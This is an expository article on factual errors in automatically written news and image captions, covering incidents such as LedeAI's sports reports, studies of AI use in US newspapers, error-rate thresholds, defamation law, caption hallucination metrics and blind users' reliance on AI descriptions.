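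In August 2023, newspapers owned by Gannett, a US chain, published dozens of high-school game reports from a service called LedeAI. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) says the reports used simple box-score data. One soccer report in the *Columbus Dispatch* became notorious because its first sentence contained the labels for the winning and losing teams' mascots instead of the mascots' names. KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* quotes the sentence, which includes both schools' names and a score of 2–1.

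An unfilled label is a typical template fault. The program had a slot for the mascot, found no value and had no instruction to leave the slot out. Probably nobody read the story before publication, since the error was obvious from the first sentence. Awful Announcing (2023) noted that LedeAI's website advertised that it published reports to clients' sites automatically.

Other complaints were about the writing, including the phrase "close encounters of the athletic kind". In WNYC Studios' *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, LedeAI defended its reports as accurate as long as the data are. That may be true, because the best-known complaints involved missing words and odd phrasing rather than wrong scores, but Gannett still paused the service.

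#### None of the three was a hallucination

The earthquake story repeated what the alert contained, and the Netflix story compared the numbers in the feed. Both were false even though they matched their data. The Swedish company United Robots likewise published false headlines after receiving wrong football scores. The *Dispatch* report left a gap where the mascots should have been but did not invent any.

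We can therefore learn little from these incidents about how often neural generators invent facts in a newsroom. Newsrooms had largely avoided such systems. *Automated Content Production* describes unpredictable errors as a barrier to using these systems and garbled text as a threat to a newspaper's credibility.

An early example closer to hallucination came from Monok, a Swedish service, though its software combines and summarises existing news articles rather than writing stories from records. *AI-powered journalism* reports that Monok's software changed "7 years-old" to "70 years-old" and described a Palestinian student at Harvard as Greek. Editors caught both errors before publication.

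### Language models in newspapers in 2025 and 2026

Few newsrooms have described letting a language model write stories from records, and none appears to have published an error count for such stories. *AI journalism mistakes* (Tobitt, 2026), a tracker from the British trade publication Press Gazette, opens with examples that did not begin with a table of data: a *New York Times* article that attributed an AI-generated summary to a Canadian politician as a quotation, a column by a fake author in the *Mississippi Free Press*, and writers who used AI against their editors' rules.

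The best evidence on how widely newspapers use AI comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It flagged 9.1% of the articles: 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

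Few of Pangram's roughly 17,000 flags are likely to be false alarms. In an independent test, it wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts, a rate that would produce about 150 false alarms here. Pangram's makers took part in the newspaper study, but a second detector gave the same result as Pangram on 88% of a sample of 1,000 articles.

Some of the heaviest AI use was in subjects where stories often start from data. Weather articles had the highest average AI-likelihood score, at 27.7%. Pangram flagged 81% of weather articles at Advance Publications, which owns several large local news sites. Advance discloses that it uses AI for weather reports, so it is the clearest named example of a publisher that may be using language models to write stories from data records. At CherryRoad Media, a chain of local newspapers, Pangram flagged 38% of sports articles.

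But a detector can't show how a text was produced. A flagged weather report might come from a language model that was given a table of temperatures, or from one that rewrote a forecaster's bulletin. A flagged game report might be a reporter's account that was edited with AI. So the study shows that AI-written text is common in these subjects, but not how much of it is data-to-text generation.

#### Disclosure

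Readers usually can't tell either. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed that AI had played a part. They then looked for the newspapers' public policies on AI:

| Policy | Newspapers |
|---|---|
| Allows AI | 12 |
| Prohibits AI | 2 |
| No public policy found | 186 |

They summarise this as 96.5% of authors and 94% of publishers not disclosing AI use. The 94% figure apparently counts the 12 newspapers whose policies allow AI as having disclosed it, although a general policy does not tell readers which articles it applies to.

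Poynter (2015) reported that each of the AP's automated earnings stories in 2014 ended with a note saying that software had generated it. The note named Automated Insights and Zacks and linked to both, so a reader who doubted a figure knew where it came from.

#### Errors in the flagged articles

Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in five of the human-written ones. Typical errors were made-up quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates.

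That difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it has several possible explanations. AI-generated articles were more common at small newspapers, which may have fewer editors, and the comparison does not separate the newspaper's effect from the AI's. The samples also cover all subjects, and the study doesn't give separate error figures for weather or sport. A model that writes a weather report from a table has few opportunities to invent a quotation, so the 41% figure may not apply to data stories.

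The 41% also doesn't mean that AI accounted for most errors in newspapers. People wrote far more of the articles, so if both samples are representative, the full collection contained about 8,500 human-written articles with a hallucinated claim and about 4,000 AI-generated ones. The 8,500 estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only five articles.

### Why incidents don't give an error rate

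An incident shows that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often. The Netflix story was one of about 3,500 that the AP released that quarter, and nobody has published a count of how many of the others were correct. If one in 1,000 of RADAR's stories were wrong, it would send out about eight faulty stories a month, spread across local newspapers, and they would probably never make national news.

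Known incidents also overrepresent errors that are easy to spot. Readers can see a placeholder left in a sentence, and people in Santa Barbara know whether there has been an earthquake. Investors follow Netflix closely, and other news outlets had reported its results correctly. An error about a small company is much easier to miss. *Automated Content Production* cites a study of 2,433 companies whose earnings the AP had not covered before automation. Within a year, the AP had published automated stories about roughly two-thirds of them. For some of those companies, there may have been no other report to compare with the AP's.

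The facts that language models invent tend to be plausible, which makes them especially easy to miss. In a report on a school game, a wrong total for one player looks much like the right one, and perhaps only people who were at the game would notice. The lack of a famous case of a language model misreporting a box score is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

To measure its error rate, a newsroom would have to check every claim in a random sample of its published stories, as the researchers did for basketball reports. RADAR already checks about one story in ten by hand, so it could probably calculate an error rate for its stories before release, but CJR, Diakopoulos, and Lindén and colleagues do not report one.

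## Why a false fact costs more in automatically written news

A false fact, such as giving Ruiz 22 points instead of 31, can do more harm in news than elsewhere because readers take news as fact, rarely see the data behind it, and sometimes act on it or republish it. The publisher then owes readers a correction and may face a defamation claim. This is true whether a person or a program wrote the story, but a program can publish thousands of stories that nobody has read, and checking them can take more time than the program saved.

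### Readers rarely check the facts themselves

Few readers seem to check the news even when checking is easy. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* describes a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Of the people who actively used chatbots for news, 44% trusted AI-generated news, but only 4% regularly clicked through to the original sources. A typical game report is harder to check because it doesn't link to the box score.

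Some readers may also assume that a journalist has checked the story. In the six-country survey covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), 33% of respondents thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publication, according to MediaPost. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who distrust it. So the people most inclined to believe a story are also the most likely to think that someone checked it.

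Readers can sometimes check a story against its data. Anyone can look up the box score of a professional game, and listed companies publish their results. Checking is harder for a school match, where the report may be the only public record. Small companies fall somewhere in between. Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016) reports that 57% of the companies in the AP's automated earnings stories had received no AP coverage before, though their investors could still read the official filings.

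### People trade on automated stories

The best evidence that people act on automated news comes from the stock market. As Nieman Lab reports, Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu studied companies that the AP began to cover only after it automated its earnings stories. They found that trading in those companies' shares increased and the shares became easier to buy and sell. According to Talking Biz News, deHaan told the AP that the extra trading lasted three to four days after a story.

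The stories contained only public information, so the researchers could separate the effect of publicity from the effect of new facts. They think private investors made most of the extra trades. They found no sign that the stories made share prices reflect the results faster or slower.

The study did not examine false stories, so it doesn't show how much money an error would cost investors. But a false story would presumably reach the same people and prompt some of them to trade. A correction a week later would come after most of that trading. It would also have to reach every newspaper that had republished the story, and the AP's correction of its Netflix error did not.

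### Corrections and defamation

Publishers can correct only the errors they know about. Scott Maier reported in 2009 that fewer than 2% of factually flawed articles in daily newspapers were followed by a correction. If the same share held for automated stories, a newsroom that had printed two corrections would have published more than 100 flawed stories.

When someone complains about an error, the publisher has to explain what went wrong. The Tow Center's *For News Organizations* says it isn't enough to reply that "the computer did it". An algorithm can't be legally responsible for an error, so liability falls on a person, such as the publisher or whoever entered the wrong data. A neural generator has no faulty rule to point to, so the publisher may only be able to say that the model made a mistake.

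In the United States, the legal risk depends partly on who the story is about. Giudicessi and Walker (2018), in *Mike Giudicessi and Leita Walker Co-Author Article for Law360 Regarding AI*, explain that a public figure suing for libel must meet a high standard of fault, while a private person may need to prove only negligence. Automated local news is often about private people, such as school athletes.

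Fault is hard to assign when no person wrote the sentence. In *Libel by Algorithm?*, Lewis and colleagues argue that news organisations can't use the defences available to Google and similar companies. Amy Kristin Sanders, a co-author, compares the question to product liability, where no single person designed the product. She also says in RJI's *A robot commits libel. Who is responsible?* that a publisher can't defend itself by saying it didn't understand the technology. A publisher that had measured its system's error rate and still released every story unread might find it especially hard to deny negligence, though this is untested.

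Most errors in data stories would not be defamatory. Giving Ruiz too few points hardly damages his reputation, but a story might do such damage if it falsely reported that a profitable company made a loss or that a referee sent off a 16-year-old for violent play.

In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich considered the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results, and the ruling shows how a court may reason about invented facts. When someone searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", the summary answered yes, described dubious business practices and connected the publisher to another company. None of the web pages cited in the summary mentioned that connection, so it was an extrinsic hallucination.

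LG München I rejected Google's argument that users could follow the links and check the summary for themselves. It held that the summary was Google's own statement, that it made complete sense without the links, and that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally free its author from liability. The judges cited earlier rulings on people who read only the headlines on a front page, and added that Google could have compared its summary with its source pages. The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The German rules it applied did not require the publisher to prove that Google was at fault.

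That reasoning seems to fit newspapers at least as well, because a newspaper presents its stories as its own and can compare each one with the data. But German courts do not ban every false AI statement. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes doctors who sought an injunction on different legal grounds and lost because the court did not consider the false statement serious enough in its context. Both cases concern search engines, so their relevance to automated news is still an inference.

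### How many errors are too many?

In 2020, Thomson and Reiter wrote that a published sports story would "almost certainly" need to have less than one error, and that 0.1 errors per story would be a better target. For medical reports that help doctors make decisions, they suggested less than 0.001. These were judgements rather than measurements, and they noted that the right figure depends on where the text appears.

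The table applies these rates to 1,000 stories. If errors occur independently at an average of $\lambda$ per story, the share of stories with at least one error is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$.

| Errors per story | Errors in 1,000 stories | Stories with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 (human sportswriters) | 1,580 | 794 |
| 1 (the proposed limit) | 1,000 | 632 |
| 0.1 (the better target) | 100 | 95 |
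| 0.001 (medical reports) | 1 | 1 |

The dispute arose from the top row. In a 2022 blog post, after his group had counted errors in professional sportswriting, Reiter withdrew the limit of one error per story, writing "mea culpa". If newspapers and websites publish human-written stories with about 1.5 errors each, a limit of one can't describe what is publishable. He now suggests that developers find out what accuracy users expect in each setting and separate important errors from unimportant ones.

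However, the human count measures the errors editors published, not the errors they would knowingly accept. An editor who noticed a wrong number would surely have corrected it. Readers who missed the error weren't tolerating it either.

At 0.1 errors per story, a service that publishes 8,000 stories a month would make about 800 errors a month. Someone who reads one of those stories runs the same risk as if it were the only one, and the other 7,999 have readers who may value them, so volume alone may not justify a stricter limit. Volume matters more to the publisher, which has to deal with every complaint. It also matters when errors share a cause, because one faulty rule or data feed can mislead thousands of readers on the same day.

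### Do readers hold machines to a stricter standard?

Replying to his own retraction, Reiter writes that in medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, people reject error rates in machines that they accept in humans. If readers treat news the same way, automated stories will have to be more accurate than those written by humans.

Surveys show that many people are wary of AI-written news. Russell and colleagues cite one in which 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about an article if they knew an AI had written it. In another, only 19% were comfortable with news generated by AI, and 30% with news written partly by AI. In its six-country survey, the Reuters Institute found that people expect AI to make news cheaper and faster to produce but less transparent and less trustworthy.

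Experimental results are less consistent. In *Readers' perception of computer-generated news*, Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2016) had 986 people each rate a sports story and a finance story, varying both the actual author and the author named on the label. People gave slightly better ratings to stories labelled as human-written, whoever had written them. But they found the stories that software had actually written more credible, though less readable. That credibility helps a publisher, but it may also make readers more likely to believe errors in such stories.

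*Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024) notes that earlier studies found a preference for human-written news, while more recent ones found few differences in perceived quality or credibility. Waddell (2026), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, also describes past results as inconsistent in direction and statistical significance. In an experiment with 820 participants, Waddell tested possible reasons for this inconsistency, such as whether people remember the authorship label and how polarised the topic is.

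The wording of the label may matter as well. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people political and lifestyle stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust and subscriptions. Both disclosures led people to check the sources more often, especially the detailed one. The sample is small, so this is tentative, but it suggests that a label could limit the harm from an error by making readers more careful. A label that links to the data would also let them check the story against it.

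These studies measured reactions to labels, but Reiter's reply is about reactions to mistakes, for which there is much less evidence. The Australian news site Crikey describes research that concluded that people tend to forgive an individual reporter's error but distrust AI in general after an AI makes one. A direct test would show people the same mistake, such as Ruiz's 22 points, under a human byline and under an AI label, then correct it and measure how much they trust the newspaper afterwards. Without such results, the stricter standard for AI is plausible but unproven.

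### How many stories a newsroom would have to check

Whatever limit a newsroom chooses, it needs to know whether its system meets it. Reading a few dozen stories won't settle the question. If 1% of all stories contain an error, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains no faulty story is

$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$

An editor would therefore see a perfect sample about 60% of the time. To rule out an error rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, the newsroom has to check $n$ stories without finding an error, where

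$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$

The table gives the results. The hours assume 25 minutes per story, the time that basketball annotators took.

| Claim about the share of faulty stories | Stories to check without finding an error | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 25 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 125 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,248 |

Showing that fewer than one story in 1,000 is faulty takes about 3,000 stories and 1,250 hours of checking, which is more than seven months of full-time work for one person. None of those stories can be faulty. If the checker finds one faulty story, the sample has to grow to about 4,750, and if there are two, to about 6,300. A system whose true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, would produce 3,000 stories without a faulty one only 22% of the time.

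People also miss errors. One annotator finds about 85% of the errors in basketball stories. If a checker spots faulty stories at the same rate, the newsroom needs roughly 3,500 clean stories instead of 3,000. It would have to repeat the test after switching models, and probably after changing the data or the prompt.

These calculations treat each story as a separate draw, which suits a neural generator. A newsroom that uses templates can learn much more from fewer stories by choosing ones that trigger different rules.

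### When checking costs more than automation saves

A newsroom could check every story before publication instead of relying on a sample, but that would undo much of the benefit of automation. In *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, Lou Ferrara of the AP says that automated earnings reports freed up 20% of staff time while the AP produced 3,700 stories a quarter.

Suppose a reporter needed an hour to write each of the 300 earnings stories the AP used to produce by hand every quarter. Automation would save those 300 hours, but checking all 3,700 stories at 25 minutes each would take about 1,540 hours, more than five times as long. An editor would have to check each story in less than five minutes for automation to save any time overall. Earnings stories are shorter than basketball reports and contain fewer facts, so five minutes might be enough for some of them, but the editor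 would still have to open the source data and compare every figure.

The result is so poor because the newsroom saves labour only on the 300 stories that people used to write, but has to check all 3,700. The other 3,400 are new, and the newsroom has to decide whether each is worth an editor's time. Automatic checks can reduce the work, but the best one in the 2021 basketball competition missed almost a third of the errors.

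### Answers that go further than their sources

Newsrooms face the same trade-off when they use language models for research. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the proposed US ban on TikTok. They gave three tools 10, 100 or all 300 documents and asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases. One of the researchers then checked the answers sentence by sentence.

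| Tool, summer 2025 | Answers with at least one hallucination |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% |
| NotebookLM | 13% |
| All 40 answers | 30% |

Hagar and colleagues think NotebookLM, a Google product, may have a lower error rate because it attaches citations to its answers. But the difference could also be due to chance, since NotebookLM's rate is based on only 15 answers, two of which had errors. The overall rate of 30% is based on 40 answers, so the true rate could be from about 18% to 45%, and newer models may do better.

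The tools rarely invented names or numbers, although they fabricated a few quotations. Most errors were interpretations stated with more confidence than the documents justified. For example, the tools described an article as written for a general audience without any evidence in the text, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention. Hagar and colleagues conclude that checking answers against the documents may cancel out the time the tools save.

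The 30% rate does not apply to stories written from records, because a box score is much shorter than 300 documents and contains no arguments to summarise. Models probably still overinterpret records, because records list what happened and readers want to know what it meant. From the Herons' table, a model can correctly report that they trailed by seven at half-time and won by seven. It may then add that they "wore down a tired Foxes defence", which nothing in the table supports.

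Loss of attribution could affect company news in particular. Suppose the data give a profit of 11 cents a share and an analysts' forecast of 13 cents. It would be accurate to write that profit was below analysts' forecasts, but not that the company missed its target, because the analysts made the forecast and the company may have expected 11 cents all along. Checking only the figures would not catch this error.

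An editor would have to check both the figures in a story generated from a long table and the claims built on them. Wrong numbers were the most common error in the early neural basketball reports, and more recent models still misread weather data. Hagar and colleagues advise journalists to check interpretations as carefully as facts, since names and figures are likely to be right, but assuming that would be risky for stories from long tables.

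### When a mistake does little harm

One argument for worrying less about false facts is that the stories newsrooms most often automate have low stakes. Thomson and Reiter themselves call sports stories "primarily entertainment". If a report credits Marsh with seven rebounds instead of six, almost nobody will act on it, and the fans who care most probably watched the game. Human sportswriters regularly make such errors without obvious harm to their readers. Many school and amateur matches would also get no report at all without automation.

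A rough calculation supports this view. Thomson and Reiter paid each annotator $8 per story. If stories average 0.1 errors and one annotator finds 85% of them, the cost of removing an error is

$\dfrac{8}{0.1 \times 0.85} \approx \$94$

A wrong rebound total does much less than $94 of harm, so at that error rate it makes sense to publish routine game reports without a full check. At the human rate of 1.58 errors per story, removing an error costs about $6, so checking is easier to justify. At 0.001 errors per story, removing one costs about $9,400, which is worth paying only if the error is serious.

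But some errors in the same story do far more harm than a wrong rebound total. An invented injury or sending-off, for example, is a false claim about a real person, who may be a child. Money can also depend on sports statistics. RotoWire's reports are for fantasy basketball players, who assemble imaginary teams and score points based on what the real players do. Some of them pay to enter contests and use such reports to choose their teams.

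An editor can catch the most harmful errors by checking only the winner, the final score and any claim about misconduct or injury against the data. This might take a minute per story, so 3,700 stories would take about 62 hours, well below the 300 hours that automation saved in the earnings example. The check would miss smaller errors, such as Marsh's extra rebound.

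## Errors in captions and data stories, and why they are judged differently

A wrong number can force a newspaper to print a correction, while the same error in an analyst's draft may take a few seconds to fix. In the 2023 blog post *How accurate do chatGPT texts need to be?*, Reiter attributes such differences to what the text is for, who checks it before anyone relies on it, and what kind of error it contains.

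Reiter's main example is a program that drafts summaries of medical consultations, which a doctor corrects before they enter the patient's record. Wrongly reporting that the patient is vomiting is a critical error, but wrongly reporting that the patient's wife is vomiting is not. The final record must have no critical errors, but the draft may have some, provided the doctor can find and fix them in a reasonable time. Errors matter even less when a program only makes suggestions to a writer, and much more when the text goes straight to readers.

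Some errors are also easier to notice. ChatGPT once wrote Reiter a weather forecast with winds from "NWAL", which readers would probably ignore. It also gave the number of general-purpose registers in a type of computer chip as 32 instead of 31, an error few students would notice. Errors are easiest to spot when the correct information is in view. A caption usually appears next to its picture or chart, but a game report seldom appears next to its box score.

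### Which caption errors look worst

In *Gradations of Error Severity in Automatic Image Descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Lu and colleagues, 2020), 61 people rated incorrect Chinese captions for seven photos. Each caption differed from a correct one by a single character. The raters saw the photo and both captions, and scored the incorrect one from 0 (worst) to 100. The examples below are all altered versions of "A man in a yellow shirt plays tennis on the tennis court."

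| Error | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | "boy" for "man" | 50.6 |
| Type of clothing | "coat" for "shirt" | 45.9 |
| Gender | "woman" for "man" | 41.0 |
| Colour of clothing | "purple" for "yellow" | 36.5 |

Each of these errors changes one character, so a score based on word overlap, such as BLEU, can't distinguish them. The raters' scores differed modestly between error types. Colour errors scored reliably worse than errors about age or clothing type, and gender errors scored reliably worse than age errors. The other differences could be due to chance.

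The researchers had expected colour to matter less than the type of clothing. They later suggested that colour errors were judged harshly because people could see them at a glance. If so, the scores partly measure how noticeable an error is, and noticeable errors tend to do less harm. A caption that describes a man's yellow shirt as purple looks careless, but it won't mislead anyone who can see the photo. The study included no blind readers, who could not notice the mistake.

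### Objects that are not in the picture

The best-known measure of hallucination in captions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It looks for the names of objects in a caption and compares them with a list of the objects that people have marked in the image. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) gives its two versions, one for objects and one for whole captions:

$\text{CHAIR}_I = \dfrac{\text{absent objects named}}{\text{all objects named}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \dfrac{\text{captions that name an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$

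The share of captions that name at least one absent object is usually much higher than the share of named objects that are absent. If one named object in ten is not in the image, and errors are independent, a caption that names seven objects has a 52% chance of including at least one that isn't there.

Papers from 2026 report very different hallucination rates, even for LLaVA-1.5, an older open model that many of them test. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) reports that when the model used a method to reduce hallucination, 4.9% of the objects it named were absent from the image, and 14.6% of its captions named at least one absent object. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) tests another method and reports that 10.0% of the named objects were absent. The difference may come from the test conditions as much as from the methods, since asking for a long description leaves more room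 for error.

Rates for some newer models follow from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, who had six open models describe 5,000 photos. They report the score that a random detector would get on one of their measures, and that score equals the share of named objects that CHAIR flags as absent:

| Model | Named objects flagged as absent |
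|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 20.8% |
| InternVL2, 8 billion | 18.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15.1% |

These figures count only the first mention of each object, which probably makes them higher than ordinary CHAIR scores, because a caption is more likely to repeat its main subject than an invented detail. CHAIR can also mistake the colour orange for the fruit, an error that the researchers filtered out, and it flags a real object if the image's annotators left it out. All four models are small, so their rates are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

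Captions tend to mention objects that are not in the image late, so a short caption is less likely to include one than a long caption. Chen, Yang and colleagues ranked objects only by how late they appeared in the caption, without using the image. This ranking placed an absent object above a real one about 80% of the time, compared with 81% for the best of the seven detectors they tested. One possible reason is that the model starts to infer new objects from those it has already named, such as a fork from a plate.

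CHAIR covers only one kind of error. A caption that calls a yellow shirt purple gets a perfect score, although the human raters liked colour errors least.

### Chart captions

A chart caption is closer to the game report, because every chart has a table of numbers behind it. Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, discuss a chart about road rage in the United States, which showed that 53% of drivers had received a rude gesture and 4% had left their vehicle to confront someone. A neural generator wrote that 4% had received a rude gesture, and added that everyone in the survey had a valid driving licence. A reader can catch the first error by looking at the chart, but can't check the claim about licences that way because the chart has no data on them.

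The two kinds of error also seem to have different causes. The researchers found that 22 of 50 captions from an older system contradicted the chart and 13 had unsupported additions. They then trained a stronger model, T5, on input that included the chart's title and placed each label next to its value. They found no contradictions in 50 of its captions, but 18 still had unsupported additions.

The additions probably came from the training data, where 20 of 50 human-written captions contained something that wasn't in the chart. To test this, the researchers inserted a machine-written sentence into each caption of a clean chart dataset. A model trained on the original captions produced no hallucinations in 50 captions, while one trained on the altered captions produced 27. This is unusually direct evidence that a generator learns from its references to add unsupported statements.

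The remedy was to delete every training sentence that an entailment check did not consider supported by the chart's data. Captions with hallucinations fell from 18 to 4 in 50. Twenty-five readers also judged captions from both models:

| Share of judgements | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Contains outside information | 38% | 17% |
| Values come from the chart | 56% | 76% |

The readers judged the captions more harshly than the researchers did, which suggests that the figure of 4 in 50 is too low. The captions also became shorter, and 28% shrank to one sentence. These models are several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

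### Readers who cannot see the image

Many blind people rely on automatic captions and can't check them against the image. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind or visually impaired Twitter users read 14 tweets with automatic captions. Four of the captions were completely wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that some would be.

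In one tweet, Hillary Clinton promised to prove wrong those who say "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant made sense of the caption by supposing that the skateboarder was an older man. She said that she trusted captions only about half the time and always asked her daughter before sharing a photo, but that she would probably have shared this one.

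Six people are too few to establish how common this is. In a second experiment, with 100 blind or visually impaired people, participants were more likely to blame a mismatch on the caption than on a missing detail when the caption's wording emphasised the chance of error. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, found that blind and low-vision evaluators tended to consider incorrect answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did.

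Users in more recent interviews were more cautious. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), participants generally could not check AI descriptions but treated them with some scepticism, and found errors most easily when they already knew the subject. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), one participant would double-check anything about medicine. When less was at stake, people often blamed errors on their own actions, such as pointing the camera badly.

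What people say in interviews may differ from what they do, as it did for the woman with the skateboarder. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 20 blind and low-vision people used an app based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, over two weeks. The app first described a photo and then answered questions about it. Its descriptions scored 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, up from 1.96 for an older captioning model in the group's previous study. But 22% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, and so were 35% of its answers about text and graphics. Some errors were as small as one digit, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg for a medication dose. Users rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5.

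Good descriptions may make the wrong answers more dangerous by giving users a reason to trust the app just before they ask about a dose. The study did not test this, and all its participants were experienced with such tools.

If the missing image is the problem, another way to check the description should help. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind and low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of images. Participants were given either one description, a list of nine from three models, or a summary of where the nine agreed and disagreed.

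| | Claims flagged per image | Reliability rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 4.76 |
| Summary of agreements and differences | 2.62 | 3.93 |

Part of the increase is an artefact, since nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. The researchers also chose difficult images. Still, participants were selective. Whether they saw one description or the summary, about three-quarters of the claims they flagged were wrong or impossible to verify from the image. When they saw only one description, they most often doubted it because it lacked detail, which is a poor indicator of whether a description is true.

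### What a data story adds to its data

A data story uses text and charts to explain what a dataset means to people who will never open it. To do that, it usually has to go beyond the data. Suppose a table shows that the Herons' average home crowd fell from 9,000 to 7,650.

| Sentence | Support in the table | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Crowds fell by 15%." | follows by arithmetic | repeat the calculation |
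| "The fall came after the club raised ticket prices." | none | look up the date of the price rise |
| "Higher prices drove fans away." | none | interview fans, or compare clubs that kept their prices |
| "Crowds collapsed." | a fall, but how large a fall is a collapse? | an editor's judgement |

Only the first sentence is strictly faithful to the table. The second and third could still be true, but a check that removes everything the table doesn't support would remove most of what makes this a story.

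A stricter rule usually applies to captions. Under the guidelines in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, annotators mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the photo shows an ordinary tropical beach, even though the photographer may well have been in Thailand. They accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. A reporter could safely print either sentence after confirming the location with the photographer.

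Data stories also contain plain mistakes. In *DATANARRATIVE*, Islam, Laskar and colleagues (2024) had one copy of GPT-4o write stories from tables and another check the description of the data, the outline and the final text. The first copy then revised its work. The researchers read 100 of the finished stories. One gave a figure of 59% as 42% and put the peak of Republican enthusiasm in October 2010 instead of September 2018. Both errors contradict the table and remained after the checks.

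Islam and colleagues call hallucination rare in these stories but give no rate. In direct comparisons, human judges rated the checked version more factually correct in 75 cases and the single-prompt version in 11. This shows that the procedure helped, but both versions of a story could still contain errors.

The tables were another possible source of error. Most of the stories came from the Pew Research Center, whose original tables were not available, so the researchers used a model to extract the numbers from the charts. In a test on 100 other charts, the model got the table right 77% of the time, so a story could match its table and still misreport the survey.

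### Data2Story: a link from each claim to its evidence

Lin, El and colleagues (2026), in *Data Journalist Agent*, describe Data2Story, a system that turns a dataset into an illustrated web article and records where its claims came from. It divides the work among seven roles, all run by Claude Opus 4.7:

1. The Detective searches the web for context and saves the address of each source.
2. The Analyst writes and runs code for the statistics, and links each result to the script that produced it.
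3. The Editor decides which findings to use and outlines the article.
4. The Designer makes charts, images, video and audio.
5. The Programmer builds the web page without adding any facts.
6. The Auditor looks for faults such as broken charts, which the Programmer then repairs.
7. The Inspector divides the page into sentences, charts and other elements, and links them to a line of code or an outside source.

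The researchers ran it on 18 datasets that people had already written about, six each from *The Economist*, the visual essay site *The Pudding*, and the community data project TidyTuesday. They recruited 53 people online. Each read one pair of articles, without being told which was which, and scored both from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

Data2Story averaged 4.21 and the human articles 3.38. Overall, 39 people preferred Data2Story, 13 preferred the human article and one called it a tie. The scores differed most on transparency about data and methods, by 1.49 points. Data2Story was clearly preferred to the articles from *The Economist* and TidyTuesday, but its scores were statistically tied with those of *The Pudding*, whose teams spend weeks on a single piece.

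About three ordinary readers judged each pair of finished articles, and nobody asked them to find errors. Their preference therefore shows that the articles were appealing and seemed well sourced, which would also be true of a convincing article with a wrong number in it.

#### What the 93% measures

To measure verifiability, the researchers had a different model, GPT-5.4, try to trace every factual claim by running code on the data or opening the cited source. It succeeded for 93% of the claims in Data2Story's articles and 25% of those in the human-written articles.

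The comparison was unequal by design. The verifier received the Inspector's links for Data2Story's articles, but only the text and the dataset for the human articles, so it had to guess how the human writers had reached each figure. Lin and colleagues say that the result measures whether a machine can trace how a claim was reached, and that a traceable claim can still be false.

The AP falsely reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71%. A link from that sentence to the calculation would have correctly shown where the figure came from, but to catch the error, an editor would have had to follow the link and remember the stock split.

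A claim can also link to a source that is wrong. Fourteen of the 18 Data2Story articles cited the human article on the same subject. For *The Pudding*, 44% of the system's claims cited the human article, partly because the text of those articles was itself the data. The new article could therefore repeat any mistake in the human one and still link to a source for it.

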